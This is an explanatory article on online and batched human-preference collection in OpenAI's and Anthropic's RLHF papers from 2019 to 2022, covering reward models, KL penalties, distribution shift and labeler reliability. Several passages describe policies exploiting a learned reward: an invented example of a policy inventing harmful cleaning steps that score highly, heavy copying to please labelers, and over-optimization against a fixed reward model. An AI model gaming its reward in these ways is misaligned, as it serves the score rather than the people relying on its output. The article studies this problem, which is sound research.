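# Online preference collection in early OpenAI and Anthropic RLHF work, 2020–2022

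## What is online preference collection, and why would old comparisons stop being enough?

Online preference collection means having people compare a language model's outputs while the model is still changing, then using their newest judgments in the next stage of training. It is part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model by trial and reward, with the reward coming from a learned estimate of what people prefer. Two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, published a series of papers on RLHF between 2019 and 2022. Their researchers wanted models that summarize, answer questions and hold conversations well. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, but most people can say which of two summaries is better.

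Each such judgment is called a comparison. The people paid to make comparisons are called labelers, or crowdworkers in Anthropic's papers. The model being trained is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for a rule that turns an input into an action. Here the input is a prompt and the action is a piece of text.

The simplest approach is to collect all the comparisons at the start, on outputs of the original model. Training then changes the policy's outputs, and after a while the comparisons cover a kind of text that the policy no longer produces. In online collection, labelers compare the new outputs as well.

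### The three steps of RLHF

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) describes OpenAI's procedure as three steps that can be repeated. The researchers started with a language model that could already summarize Reddit posts, sampled several summaries of each post, and asked labelers to pick the better of two.

Next they fitted a reward model, which is a model that reads a prompt and an output and returns a single number, the score. (Anthropic's name for it is a preference model.) Fitting means adjusting the reward model until the outputs that labelers preferred score higher than the ones they turned down. The quantity to minimize is

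$$\text{loss}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the output that won the comparison, $y_l$ the one that lost, $r$ the score, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over all the comparisons. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the winner's score is 2 points ahead, that comparison adds 0.13 to the loss before averaging. A tie adds 0.69, and a winner that trails by 2 points adds 2.13, so confident mistakes cost the most.

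The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score would not change it. The zero point is therefore a convention, and Stiennon and colleagues set it at the average score of the human-written summaries in their dataset. An earlier OpenAI paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), used a four-way version of the loss. Labelers compared four outputs at a time, to spread the effort of reading the prompt over more options. With only two options, that loss reduces to the one above.

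The last step trains the policy to earn high scores. All the OpenAI and Anthropic projects used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) for this, an algorithm that lets the policy write outputs and then shifts probability, in small steps, towards those that scored better than expected. The score is only part of the reward, however. The full reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

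where $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_0$ is the policy it started from, and $\beta$ is a coefficient that the researchers choose. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the log ratio is the KL divergence between the two policies, a measure in nats (natural-log units) of how far the policy has moved. So the average reward is the average score minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence.

Stiennon and colleagues set $\beta$ at 0.05 for their main policies. If the trained policy is about 22,000 times as likely to write a summary as the starting policy was, the log ratio is 10 nats and the penalty is half a point of reward. Their two final policies ended 18 and 14 nats from their starting points, for average penalties of 0.9 and 0.7 points. At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, kept the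 formula but set the coefficient at 0.001. Their policies typically stayed within 100 nats of the start, so the penalty was less than a tenth of a point, and they suspected it was unnecessary.

### What a gap in score means

A score on its own means nothing; the gap between two scores is a prediction. For outputs $A$ and $B$ to the same prompt, the reward model's estimate of how often people will prefer $A$ is

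$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

This is the function $\sigma$ from the loss, applied to the gap, so fitting the reward model means making these predictions match the labelers' choices. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the gap as the log odds that a labeler will prefer one response to the other.

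Equal scores predict that preferences will split evenly. A gap of 1 predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring output 73% of the time, a gap of 2 predicts 88%, and a gap of 3 predicts 95%. Each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7 but adds less and less to the percentage. Stiennon and colleagues interpreted their scores this way when they checked the human-written summaries they had filtered out of their dataset. These summaries scored more than 0.5 points lower on average, and a gap of 0.5 corresponds to odds of about 1.6 to 1 against them.

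The same gap converts into Elo, the rating system from chess, in which a lead of 400 points stands for odds of ten to one. Setting $e^{\Delta r}$ equal to $10^{\Delta \text{Elo}/400}$ and solving gives

$$\Delta \text{Elo} = \frac{400}{\ln 10}\,\Delta r \approx 174\,\Delta r$$

so one point of score is worth about 174 Elo points, and two points about 350. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, a paper on an OpenAI model that answers questions with the help of a web browser, simply call the reward an Elo score on a different scale. Bai and colleagues print the 174 as well, next to a formula for the win fraction, $1/(1+10^{\Delta/400})$, in which the sign needs care: it gives the right answer only if $\Delta$ is the opponent's rating minus the model's own.

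Although the two scales carry the same information, Bai and colleagues keep both to distinguish the reward model's predictions, which they quote as scores, from crowdworkers' actual choices, which they quote as Elo. If a policy's average score rises by 2 points during training, its Elo rating among crowdworkers should rise by about 350. If the Elo rating rises by less, the reward model has overestimated the improvement.

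### Distribution shift

A reward model that predicts well at the start of training can give outputs scores that are too high later on. The usual explanation is distribution shift, which happens when a model has to work on data unlike the data it was trained on. As Ziegler and colleagues explained in 2019, if the trained policy differs a lot from the original one, a reward model fitted to the original policy's outputs has to score the trained policy's outputs without any direct evidence about them.

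In an invented example, a user asks how to get red wine out of a cotton shirt, and the original model writes only mediocre answers. Some say to wash the shirt, while others say to put salt on the stain, rinse it with cold water and then wash it. Labelers prefer the second kind, and the reward model learns to give higher scores to answers with more concrete steps, which fits every comparison it has. Suppose the first kind scores 0 and the second scores 1.

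Training now pushes the policy towards concrete steps, and it soon writes an answer with twelve steps, exact temperatures and the name of a cleaning product. Several of the steps are made up, and one would set the stain permanently. The reward model applies the pattern it learned and gives this answer a 4, which predicts that 95% of people would choose it over the salt answer. Anyone who does their own laundry would choose the salt. The old comparisons could not have corrected the score, because the original model never wrote a long answer with false steps, so no labeler had the chance to reject one.

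The shift in this example is worse than random drift because PPO pushes the policy toward outputs with high scores. An unusual output can score highly because it is good or because the reward model's score is too high, and PPO reinforces it either way. Stiennon and colleagues later measured this effect by optimizing policies more and more strongly against one reward model, until labelers liked the summaries less and less.

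A formula in Ziegler and colleagues' paper shows how far the search could go in principle. The policy that earns the most reward under the KL penalty is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is the starting policy with every output reweighted by its score. With $\beta$ at 0.05, a one-point advantage in score multiplies an output's relative weight by $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. An answer that the starting policy would almost never have written can become the normal one if the reward model scores it a point higher. Actual training runs stop well short of this optimum. In a test with a known, artificial reward, Ziegler and colleagues still found a significant gap after two million sampled outputs.

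The prompts can shift too. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained an OpenAI model to summarize passages of a novel, then to summarize those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. During training, the inputs for the higher levels came from earlier models. When the newly trained model summarized a whole book by itself, those inputs were its own summaries, which were outside its training data. Wu and colleagues did not systematically measure how much harm this did.

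There are two ways to respond. One is to keep the policy close to where it started, so that it keeps writing the kind of text the reward model was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues say the KL penalty helps do this, and that it also keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single style of output. Ouyang and colleagues and Nakano and colleagues added the penalty to limit over-optimization, which means raising the score past the point where people still see an improvement. But the penalty discourages good departures from the starting policy as well as bad ones, so a tight limit also restricts how much the policy can improve.

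The alternative is to keep collecting comparisons as the policy changes. Researchers sample outputs from the newly trained policy, have labelers compare them, and refit the reward model on the old and new data together. In the laundry example, labelers would now compare pairs of twelve-step answers and prefer the ones without the harmful step, and the reward model could learn that steps count only when they are sound. The next round of training changes the policy again, so the process has to be repeated, which takes more of the labelers' time. One reason Bai and colleagues give for their own program is that new comparisons let the reward model keep up as the policies improve.

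The OpenAI and Anthropic projects mostly combined fresh comparisons with a penalty on the policy for moving away from its starting point, but the balance differed. Anthropic's penalty was so light that it did little to limit this movement, so Anthropic had to rely much more on fresh comparisons.

How much a given project needs new comparisons is an empirical question, because a reward model may generalize well to text somewhat better than any it trained on. In the *Preference Data* chapter of his RLHF textbook, Lambert treats data from the current model as important for good results, but he notes that the need for it "is not well documented" and cites the multi-stage training of early Claude models and Llama 2 as indirect support.

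### What "online" means in these papers

The papers use "online" in different senses. For Ziegler and colleagues in 2019, online collection meant gathering labels during a single training run. As the policy trained, labelers compared its latest outputs, and the researchers refitted the reward model. Offline collection meant that every comparison used outputs from the original language model. They found the online system hard to debug and its label quality hard to control, so they recommended a middle course called batched collection. Labelers compare a batch of outputs, researchers fit the reward model and train a policy against the frozen model, and labelers then compare a batch from the new policy.

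Stiennon and colleagues followed that advice a year later and described the change as a move "entirely to the offline setting". They alternated between sending large batches to labelers and retraining on everything collected so far. Under the 2019 definition this was not offline, because the later batches included summaries from policies already trained with RLHF.

At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues called their program iterated online RLHF, but warned that their use of "online" was unconventional. They trained a new model in each round, whereas "online" ordinarily implies continuous updates to the same model. Anthropic's training procedure therefore resembles what OpenAI called "offline" in 2020 more than what OpenAI called "online" in 2019. Its distinguishing features were its quick pace, with new policies roughly every week for about five weeks, and the use of those policies to produce the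 text that crowdworkers compared.

Writers today often say "on-policy" instead. In reinforcement learning, that term strictly means data from the most recent version of the policy. Lambert notes that people who work with preference data use it more loosely, for outputs from the current family of models.

All the senses of online collection involve gathering new comparisons of a policy's outputs as the policy changes, then retraining the reward model on them. In this broad sense, projects from 2020 to 2022 collected preferences online to different degrees.

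| Year | Paper | Laboratory | Task | Where the comparisons came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | OpenAI | Continuing text in a set style; summarizing | The current policy during one training run, with an offline version alongside |
| 2020 | Stiennon and colleagues | OpenAI | Summarizing Reddit posts | Large batches from many sources, trained policies among them |
| 2021 | Wu and colleagues | OpenAI | Summarizing whole novels | Repeated rounds on the best policy of the moment |
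| 2021 | Nakano and colleagues | OpenAI | Answering questions with a web browser | An ad hoc mixture of models of different sizes and training |
| 2022 | Ouyang and colleagues | OpenAI | Following written instructions | Mostly supervised policies, with some from PPO policies |
| 2022 | Bai and colleagues | Anthropic | Helpful and harmless conversation | A static dataset first, then roughly weekly rounds with new RLHF policies |

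## What did OpenAI's 2019 experiment show about labels gathered during training?

In 2019 Ziegler and colleagues tested whether a reward model needs labels on the policy's outputs during training, or whether labels on the original model's outputs are enough. The policy was the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's text generator from that year. In two style tasks, it continued a short book excerpt by a sentence or so, and the continuation had to be cheerful in one task and full of physical detail in the other. In the summarization tasks, it summarized Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset or news articles from CNN and the *Daily Mail*. Freelancers working through the labeling company Scale AI picked the best of four outputs for each prompt, and each pick counted as one label.

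### How the labels arrived

An online run began like an offline one, with labels on GPT-2's own outputs and a reward model fitted to them. The policy then trained for two million episodes, each consisting of one prompt and one output, while new labels came in. A schedule set how many labels the researchers needed before the $n$-th episode could start:

$$l(n) = N - (N - N_0)(1-t)^2$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of labels collected before training, $N$ is the total for the whole run, and $t$ is the fraction of the two million episodes already completed. The subtracted term is the number of labels still to come, which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. Halfway through training, $(1-t)^2$ is 1/4, so 75% of the labels collected during training are already due. A run that starts with 10,000 labels and ends with 60,000 needs 47,500 of them by the midpoint, but only 500 more in the last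 tenth of training. This schedule makes sense if labels are expensive, because a label that arrives early can influence more of the training.

If the labels fell behind schedule, training paused until they caught up. The system always kept at least 1,000 unanswered queries with the labelers.

The researchers trained the reward model once before the first episode and 19 more times during the run. Each time, they started from the original GPT-2, with a random final layer, and made a single pass through every label collected so far. They also rescaled each new reward model so that its scores on the original model's outputs had a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Otherwise, replacing the reward model mid-run could have changed the size of the reward relative to the KL penalty.

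The 19 retrainings were evenly spaced by label count, and labels arrived faster early in training, so 14 or 15 of the retrainings fell in the first half. By the same arithmetic, the last retraining that could affect the policy came about 77% of the way through. Even in the most continuous of the OpenAI and Anthropic systems, the policy therefore trained against a fixed reward model for roughly its last 450,000 episodes.

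Most queries showed four outputs from a single policy. Separate queries showed two outputs from the original GPT-2 and two from the current policy, so the researchers could track how often labelers preferred the current policy's outputs. They also added these labels to the training data, which gave the reward model some direct comparisons between the two models' outputs.

### Online against offline

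After training, the researchers asked labelers to compare the online and offline policies on 1,024 prompts per task, with three labelers voting on each prompt. Both policies in each comparison had trained on the same number of labels.

| Task | Labels per policy | Online policy won | Offline policy won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful continuation | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuation | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
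| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Online collection made no visible difference to style, but it seems to have helped with summaries. The size of the benefit is less clear because Ziegler and colleagues give two figures for the online policy's share on Reddit posts, 71% in their introduction and 64% in their table of results. The table is the safer source because it comes with a sample size and a voting procedure.

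With 1,024 prompts, the sampling error on these percentages is only about 1.5 points. Variation between training runs is a much larger source of error, since two runs with identical settings can produce quite different policies. Ziegler and colleagues left error bars off their plots of the style results because they had no estimate of this variation. Repeating a run meant paying for a new set of human labels.

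The paper's other comparisons give some idea of how much luck in training could affect the results. On Reddit posts, the online policy with 60,000 labels beat one with 15,000 labels 79% of the time, but lost to one with 30,000 labels 60% of the time. On news, it beat the policy with 30,000 labels and narrowly lost to the one with 15,000. Extra labels probably did not make the policies worse, so luck may well account for a swing of 10 points from an even split. The online policies' advantage was slightly larger, at 14 or 15 points from even.

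The online policy also scored higher on ROUGE, an automatic measure of how many words and phrases a summary shares with a human-written one. On news, the online policy averaged 28.7 and the offline one 25.6, while on Reddit posts the two were almost level. Ziegler and colleagues warned that the gap on news might be "largely noise", and the online policy trained on only 15,000 labels did score higher than both, at 29.6. The evidence for online collection is that it came out ahead on both summarization datasets and both measures, but no single result is convincing.

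The researchers suggested that the tasks differed because style needs very little data. Policies trained offline on 5,000 labels did nearly as well as policies trained on 20,000, and earlier work had shown that a language model can learn to recognize sentiment from a handful of labeled examples. A reward model that can already recognize a cheerful sentence may also score unfamiliar cheerful sentences correctly. The researchers also adjusted the KL penalty during the style runs to keep the policies about 10 nats from the original model for cheerfulness and 6 for description, which limited how unfamiliar the outputs could become.

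The penalty may also explain why offline training had gone worse in an earlier setting. In *on learning to summarize* (2020), a blog post about OpenAI's two summarization papers, nostalgebraist was puzzled that the 2017 paper introducing the method had warned of "bizarre behavior" when the reward model was trained offline. A commenter suggested that the 2017 system had no KL penalty to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model's errors. This fits the results on style, although Ziegler and colleagues did not test it by comparing online and offline collection with and without the penalty.

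### Copying

Labelers preferred the online policy's summaries to the human-written ones for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles. Ziegler and colleagues found these results worrying because the policy had mostly learned to copy. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news, compared with about 4% and 8% for the original GPT-2.

One post in the paper is by a musician who admires a singer called Emma. It opens by saying that the musician had meant to post the text on YouTube. The policy skipped this remark and copied the next four sentences, dropping only one adjective. The poster's own summary was "Emma music gud yes very love magic", so a labeler could reasonably have chosen the copied version.

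Copying also kept the summaries accurate. The researchers checked 30 summaries per model from each dataset and found that 26 of the online policy's Reddit summaries and 29 of its news summaries contained only claims that the source supported. For the original GPT-2, the count was 6 on each dataset. For a version of GPT-2 trained on human-written summaries, it was 8 on Reddit and 19 on news, because that model often swapped names or joined unrelated facts when it paraphrased. OpenAI had told the labelers to penalize inaccuracy but had not told them to penalize copying, so they were likely to prefer the sentences that the early policy occasionally copied, and training made copying more common.

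However, accuracy does not fully explain the labelers' choices. They also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary, 97% of the time on Reddit posts and 89% on news. They even preferred those three sentences to the trained policy's summaries, by 55% to 45% on Reddit posts and 60% to 40% on news. The researchers disagreed with the labelers in a post published with the paper, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), saying they found the human-written summaries accurate and better at conveying the overall message. They thought labelers wanted to work quickly and could do so by choosing whichever summary copied from the source.

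The agreement rates offer some support for this. In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues report agreeing with labelers on 46% of four-way choices about Reddit summaries, where random picks would agree 25% of the time. But the more detailed table in their appendix gives that rate as 38%, with an error of 5 points, and lists 46% as the rate at which labelers agreed with each other. The authors agreed with each other 61% of the time. If the table is right, labelers agreed with each other somewhat more than with the authors, as they would if they shared a shortcut that the authors did not use. On the cheerfulness task, labelers instead agreed more with the authors (44%) than with each other (38%), which looks more like carelessness than a different standard. The differences are small compared with the errors, and all the queries in this check used the original model's outputs, so the rates do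 not show how well anyone agreed once the policy was copying heavily.

OpenAI's next summarization project suggests that the shortcut mattered more for Reddit posts than for news. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their labelers much more closely, and the labelers rated simple copying poorly on Reddit posts. On news, the labelers still preferred an article's first three sentences to the human-written summary, and the researchers generally agreed when they checked for themselves.

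The people who compared the online and offline policies came from the same workforce that had supplied the training labels, which complicates the case for online collection. The online policy's win shows that it fitted those labelers' preferences better, and Ziegler and colleagues called this kind of evaluation "perilous". They also noted that the offline policy's summaries were often inaccurate, so some of the online policy's advantage was probably real. But fresh labels correct a reward model only where it disagrees with the labelers. If labelers reward copying for the wrong reasons, collecting more of their judgments on a policy that copies will reinforce the copying.

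### Why OpenAI moved to batches

Ziegler and colleagues concluded that their best summaries had required online collection, but they also recommended abandoning continuous collection, mostly for practical reasons. Labeling, reward model training and policy training ran at the same time, so a bug in any one of them broke the whole run. To find the bug, the team often had to switch an experiment to offline mode and then back.

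The effect on label quality was more serious. OpenAI typically needed labels from Scale about 30 minutes after the policy generated the outputs, which left little time to check the labels. By the time Scale identified a careless worker, OpenAI might already have trained the reward model on some of that worker's labels. The researchers often discovered a drop in quality only after the training run ended.

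Online collection also weakened the tests that Scale used to catch careless workers. Scale had trusted labelers judge a large set of the original GPT-2's outputs, kept the queries on which several of them agreed, and mixed these in with the freelancers' ordinary work. A freelancer could not tell a test from a real query at the start of a run, but as the policy changed, its outputs looked less like those in the tests. A freelancer could then have learned to take care over the tests and rush through the rest. Even for an honest worker, doing well on the old outputs was weaker evidence of good judgment on the new ones.

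The researchers first asked labelers to rate outputs from 1 to 10, but the scores drifted during training as labelers got used to what the current policy wrote. Picking the best of four outputs avoids this because it needs no fixed scale.

In one run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward, so the policy learned to produce the text labelers liked least. The error also reversed the KL penalty in a way that kept the text fluent. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the policy soon wrote only that, no matter how innocent the prompt. The researchers were asleep and noticed only when training had finished. They suggested letting any labeler stop a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can by pulling a cord.

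In the batched approach that Ziegler and colleagues recommended, a slow round of labeling does not interrupt training, and researchers can check the labels before training on them. They can also use existing methods to choose the most informative outputs to label. Ziegler and colleagues did not test batching themselves, but they cited a 2016 study in which batched and online training performed about equally well in simulations of a simple dialogue system.

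OpenAI's researchers believed that poor label quality was the main limit on their results and that online collection had made it worse. A commenter on nostalgebraist's post may have run into another limit when using OpenAI's method to generate music in a text notation. The commenter had personally rated the results, so the labels matched the intended taste. The commenter let the policy drift far from its starting point, hoping that labeling the strange pieces it found would improve the reward model, but the policy kept finding slightly different versions of the same tricks. The commenter suspected that the reward model was too small to learn the preference from the available labels. Stiennon and colleagues moved to batches, larger models and closer supervision of labelers all at once, so it is unclear from their better results how much of the problem had come from continuous collection.

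## How did OpenAI's summarization project collect comparisons in batches?

In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues trained models on only one of the 2019 tasks, summarizing Reddit posts. The TL;DR dataset pairs about 3 million posts with short summaries by the people who wrote them. The researchers filtered it down to 123,169 posts, about two thirds of them on relationships. They kept only posts whose summary was 24 to 48 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), to limit the effect of length on quality. They wanted summaries of under 48 tokens that would convey the post faithfully to someone who could read only the summary. They didn't train on news articles, because a model can summarize those very well by copying the opening sentences. They used news articles only to test the models on unfamiliar text.

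The models had the same design as GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of that year, and came in two main sizes, 1.3 billion (1.3B) and 6.7 billion (6.7B) parameters. OpenAI first trained each one to imitate the human-written summaries, producing a supervised model. Both the policies and the reward models started from a supervised model.

The team planned to repeat the batched cycle that Ziegler and colleagues had recommended, retraining the reward model each time on all the labels collected so far. But Stiennon and colleagues wrote in an appendix, "We didn't have a systematic plan for which policies to sample from." They chose whatever seemed best at the time, and thought a simpler and more systematic approach would probably give the same results.

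### Four rounds of labels

The same appendix lists how many labels each reward model trained on and which policies wrote the summaries. The totals and percentages below are calculated from that list.

The first reward model, rm1, had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 10,790 labels. Half of the labels compared two summaries from a supervised model with 750 million parameters, and the other half compared one of that model's summaries with the human-written summary.

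The second round added 31,124 labels, nearly half of the final training set. More than three quarters of them compared summaries from a new 1.3B supervised model with each other or with human ones. The reward model, rm1, influenced only 4,192 of the pairs. The researchers sampled eight summaries of a post from the supervised model and kept the one that rm1 scored highest. This best-of-8 sampling requires no training, but the summaries it selects resemble those of a mildly optimized policy.

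The third round, a small one with 5,231 labels, was the first to include summaries from a policy trained with PPO. They appeared in about half of its pairs. The policy was trained with a KL coefficient of 0.35, seven times the final value, and ended only 1.8 nats from its starting point. Best-of-8 sampling moves the output distribution by 1.2 nats, so this policy had not gone much further. It was trained against rm1, although rm2 had by then been trained on almost four times as many labels. This was probably because rm2 had 6.7B parameters and the researchers matched each policy with a reward model of the same size.

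The fourth round added 17,564 labels and relied much more on trained policies. Three new 1.3B policies had been trained against rm3 with KL penalty coefficients of 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and had ended at KL divergences of 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats, respectively, from their starting policy. The researchers then fitted the final reward models, one of each size, on all the data collected so far and trained the final policies against them.

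| Reward model | New labels | Labels in total | New pairs with only supervised or human summaries | New pairs with a best-of-N summary but no PPO summary | New pairs with a PPO summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| rm1 | 10,790 | 10,790 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| rm2 | 31,124 | 41,914 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| rm3 | 5,231 | 47,145 | 8% | 42% | 50% |
| rm4 | 17,564 | 64,709 | 14% | 17% | 69% |
| All rounds | 64,709 | | 63% | 14% | 23% |

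The sum is 123 less than the 64,832 comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues report for the dataset, but the difference is too small to affect the percentages.

By the end of the project, the researchers were mostly asking labelers to compare summaries from recently trained policies. But they also trained every reward model on all the earlier labels, so fewer than a quarter of the final reward models' training pairs included a PPO summary. The summaries in the other pairs came from supervised models, sometimes with best-of-N selection, and from Reddit users.

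The last round probably covered the final 1.3B policy better than the 23% suggests. One of the three policies sampled in that round had the same starting point and KL coefficient as the final policy, and it ended 19.0 nats from that starting point, compared with 18.0 for the final policy. The reward model's training set included 4,677 pairs with a summary from this earlier policy. The two policies may still have written different kinds of summaries, since policies can move equally far in different directions.

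The training data included summaries from four PPO policies, all with 1.3B parameters. Its only summaries from 6.7B models came from supervised ones, so the final 6.7B policy had no PPO predecessor of its own size in the data. The researchers did not repeat the loop after training the final policies. Labelers compared those policies' summaries to evaluate them, but the researchers used none of these comparisons to train the reported reward models.

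The files that Stiennon and colleagues released divide the training labels into eight numbered batches, and the later batches are mainly for evaluation. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which used the dataset, reports 93,000 pairs for training and 86,000 for validation. The training figure is well above the original total. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) used the same larger training split in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, an open reproduction of the project, and remarked that the batches had little documentation.

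### Supervising the labelers

In 2019, labelers had liked copied sentences more than the researchers did. To avoid another mismatch, Stiennon and colleagues first made many comparisons themselves, discussed their disagreements with a few early labelers, and wrote detailed instructions. The instructions gave most weight to whether a summary captured the essence of the post, followed by clarity and accuracy.

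About 80 contractors judged summaries for the project, according to OpenAI's blog post *Learning to summarize with human feedback*. OpenAI paid them by the hour rather than per summary, so they had less reason to rush. New contractors were paid to train on a shared set of comparisons, and for some of these they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Those who were too slow or disagreed with the researchers too often did not continue. The rest could ask the researchers questions in a chat room, during office hours or on video calls.

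Before seeing the post, a labeler wrote down what each summary seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss after reading the post. The labeler then read the post and used a nine-point scale to record which summary was better and how confident they were.

One record in the data released by Stiennon and colleagues concerns a car accident in the Netherlands. The poster's car had slid two or three meters after a collision, and the poster wanted the other driver's speed investigated. A summary by one of the last round's PPO policies said the accident caused "2-3m damage to my car". From that summary alone, the labeler could only ask whether fast driving had caused the accident. The labeler also noted that it was hard to tell from the human-written summary what had happened. With the post in view, the labeler chose the human-written summary and recorded an 8 on the scale. A label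 like this gives the reward model evidence against a mistake that one of the new policies made.

Stiennon and colleagues trained the reward model only on which summary the labeler preferred. They used the labelers' confidence ratings to build a cleaner validation set. For each labeler, they found a confidence level above which they expected agreement with the researchers to average 80%, and they used only labels above that level to choose between reward models.

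They also tried removing doubtful labels from the training data, which generally made the reward model less accurate. Low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones but still better than having no label. Leaving out labels from the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

Gooding and Mansoor (2023), in *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, later reached a compatible result with the same dataset. They trained four reward models on 2,000 comparisons each. The first set contained the comparisons with the most agreement between labelers, the second contained those with the least, the third covered a range of agreement levels, and the fourth was a random sample. The reward model trained on the range was the most accurate on held-out comparisons, and the one trained on the least agreement was clearly the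 worst. Close calls seem to be useful alongside easier comparisons but poor training data on their own.

### How reliable were the labels?

When labelers and researchers judged the same pairs from the 1.3B supervised model, they agreed 77% of the time (standard error 2 points), about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%, standard error 4 points). Random guessing would give 50% agreement. Much of the disagreement probably reflects how close and subjective the comparisons were. When researchers first discussed a comparison with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time.

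Stiennon and colleagues estimated that labelers agreed with researchers 73% of the time across the whole training set. In the part of the data with enough overlap to check, a majority vote among three labelers raised agreement with researchers from 72% to 77%. But three votes required three times as much labor, so the researchers usually collected one label per comparison in order to label more comparisons. Only 10–20% of each labeler's questions came from a shared pool, which the researchers used to measure agreement and to show labelers where they differed.

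Researchers agreed with each other least on the newest kind of data, pairs of summaries sampled from the same PPO policy. They agreed about 65% of the time on these pairs, compared with about 80% when one summary came from a supervised model and the other from a human. About half of the labels in the last round were for same-policy pairs. These labels train the reward model to distinguish better from worse summaries written by such a policy, but they are noisier because the two summaries are often similar in quality. Fresh labels may therefore contain less information than an equal number of old ones, even though they are more relevant to the policy.

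The same difficulty complicates any test of the final reward model on the final policy. The 6.7B reward model agreed with labelers on 70% of pairs from the 6.7B supervised model, but on only 62% of pairs from the 6.7B PPO policy. Distribution shift could be responsible, since the reward model had never trained on that policy's summaries. However, the labelers' agreement with each other also fell, from 71% to 60% (±6 points), so the reward model's drop could mostly reflect harder comparisons.

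Collecting comparisons in batches also risked what Stiennon and colleagues called labeler drift. If labelers gradually changed their standards, labels from different months would differ for reasons unrelated to the summaries, and a new policy might look better or worse than it was. To check for this, most batches included some comparisons between a supervised model's summaries and human-written ones. A change in how often labelers preferred the human-written summaries would have suggested drift, but the rate stayed roughly constant, within noise.

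This check could detect large drifts better than small ones. In the third round, the training data contain only 438 comparisons between the current 1.3B supervised model and human summaries, so sampling error alone could shift the rate by 2 or 3 points. The supervised model also changed from round to round. Because the check used familiar kinds of text, labelers could have passed it even if they had changed how they judged the newer policies' summaries.

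### Results and cost

Labelers preferred the final 1.3B policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a supervised model ten times as large. They preferred the 6.7B policy's summaries about 70% of the time.

Length explains some of this. The policies learned to write summaries close to the maximum length, which labelers tended to prefer. To estimate the effect, the researchers fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from the identities of the two policies and the ratio of the summaries' lengths, then calculated win rates for summaries of equal length. The 6.7B policy's win rate fell to about 65%. Length accounted for roughly a third of its advantage over the supervised model of the same size.

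In a separate evaluation on a scale of 1 to 7, labelers gave the top overall score to 45% of the 6.7B policy's summaries, 20% of the 6.7B supervised model's, and 23% of the human summaries. The heavy copying seen in 2019 did not recur, as 46% of the 6.7B policy's text matched the post on a measure based on overlapping word pairs, compared with 49% for the supervised model.

These evaluations shared a weakness with those of 2019. As nostalgebraist pointed out in *on learning to summarize*, the evaluators seemed to be the same labelers who had supplied the training data. This concern is reduced somewhat because, in the main evaluation, the researchers agreed with labelers 73% of the time, as often as labelers agreed with each other. The labelers were therefore probably not rewarding something that the researchers would have rejected. But the researchers had trained the labelers to share their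 standards, so this agreement doesn't show that outsiders would approve.

Labelers' familiarity with Reddit summaries does not as easily explain the results on news. The 6.7B policy had trained only on Reddit posts, yet labelers gave its news summaries an average of 5.25 out of 7. A model of the same size trained on human-written news summaries averaged 5.4, and its summaries were nearly twice as long.

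The training set took thousands of hours of labelers' time, or a little under a minute per comparison for every thousand hours. Training the 6.7B policy with PPO took about 320 GPU-days. These labor and compute requirements were a strong practical reason to explore with 1.3B policies and to keep the number of rounds small.

The researchers could not afford to have labelers spend the same amount of time writing good summaries for a supervised model to imitate. They therefore compared a policy that benefited from thousands of hours of careful human work with supervised models that learned from whatever Reddit users had written. Some of the policy's advantage might come from the amount of human work rather than its form.

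### Fresh labels or just more labels?

The project shows that collecting comparisons in a few large batches, with trained policies contributing more and more of the summaries, can produce a much better summarizer. It does not show how much the fresh summaries contributed. To measure that, the researchers could have trained two reward models on the 47,145 labels behind rm3 plus equally large sets of new labels. One set would compare summaries from the new PPO policies, and the other would compare summaries from supervised models. If policies trained against the two reward models differed consistently, the source of the newly compared summaries would be the likely cause. Stiennon and colleagues did not run this kind of experiment.

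Differences between the project's successive reward models cannot be attributed to fresher labels alone. Each model also had more labels than the last, and the researchers improved the hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) and cleaned the dataset between rounds. Model size differed too, with 1.3B parameters in rm1 and 6.7B in rm2. The order of the data and the random starting values of the final layer affected the results enough that the researchers trained between 3 and 10 copies of a reward model and kept the best.

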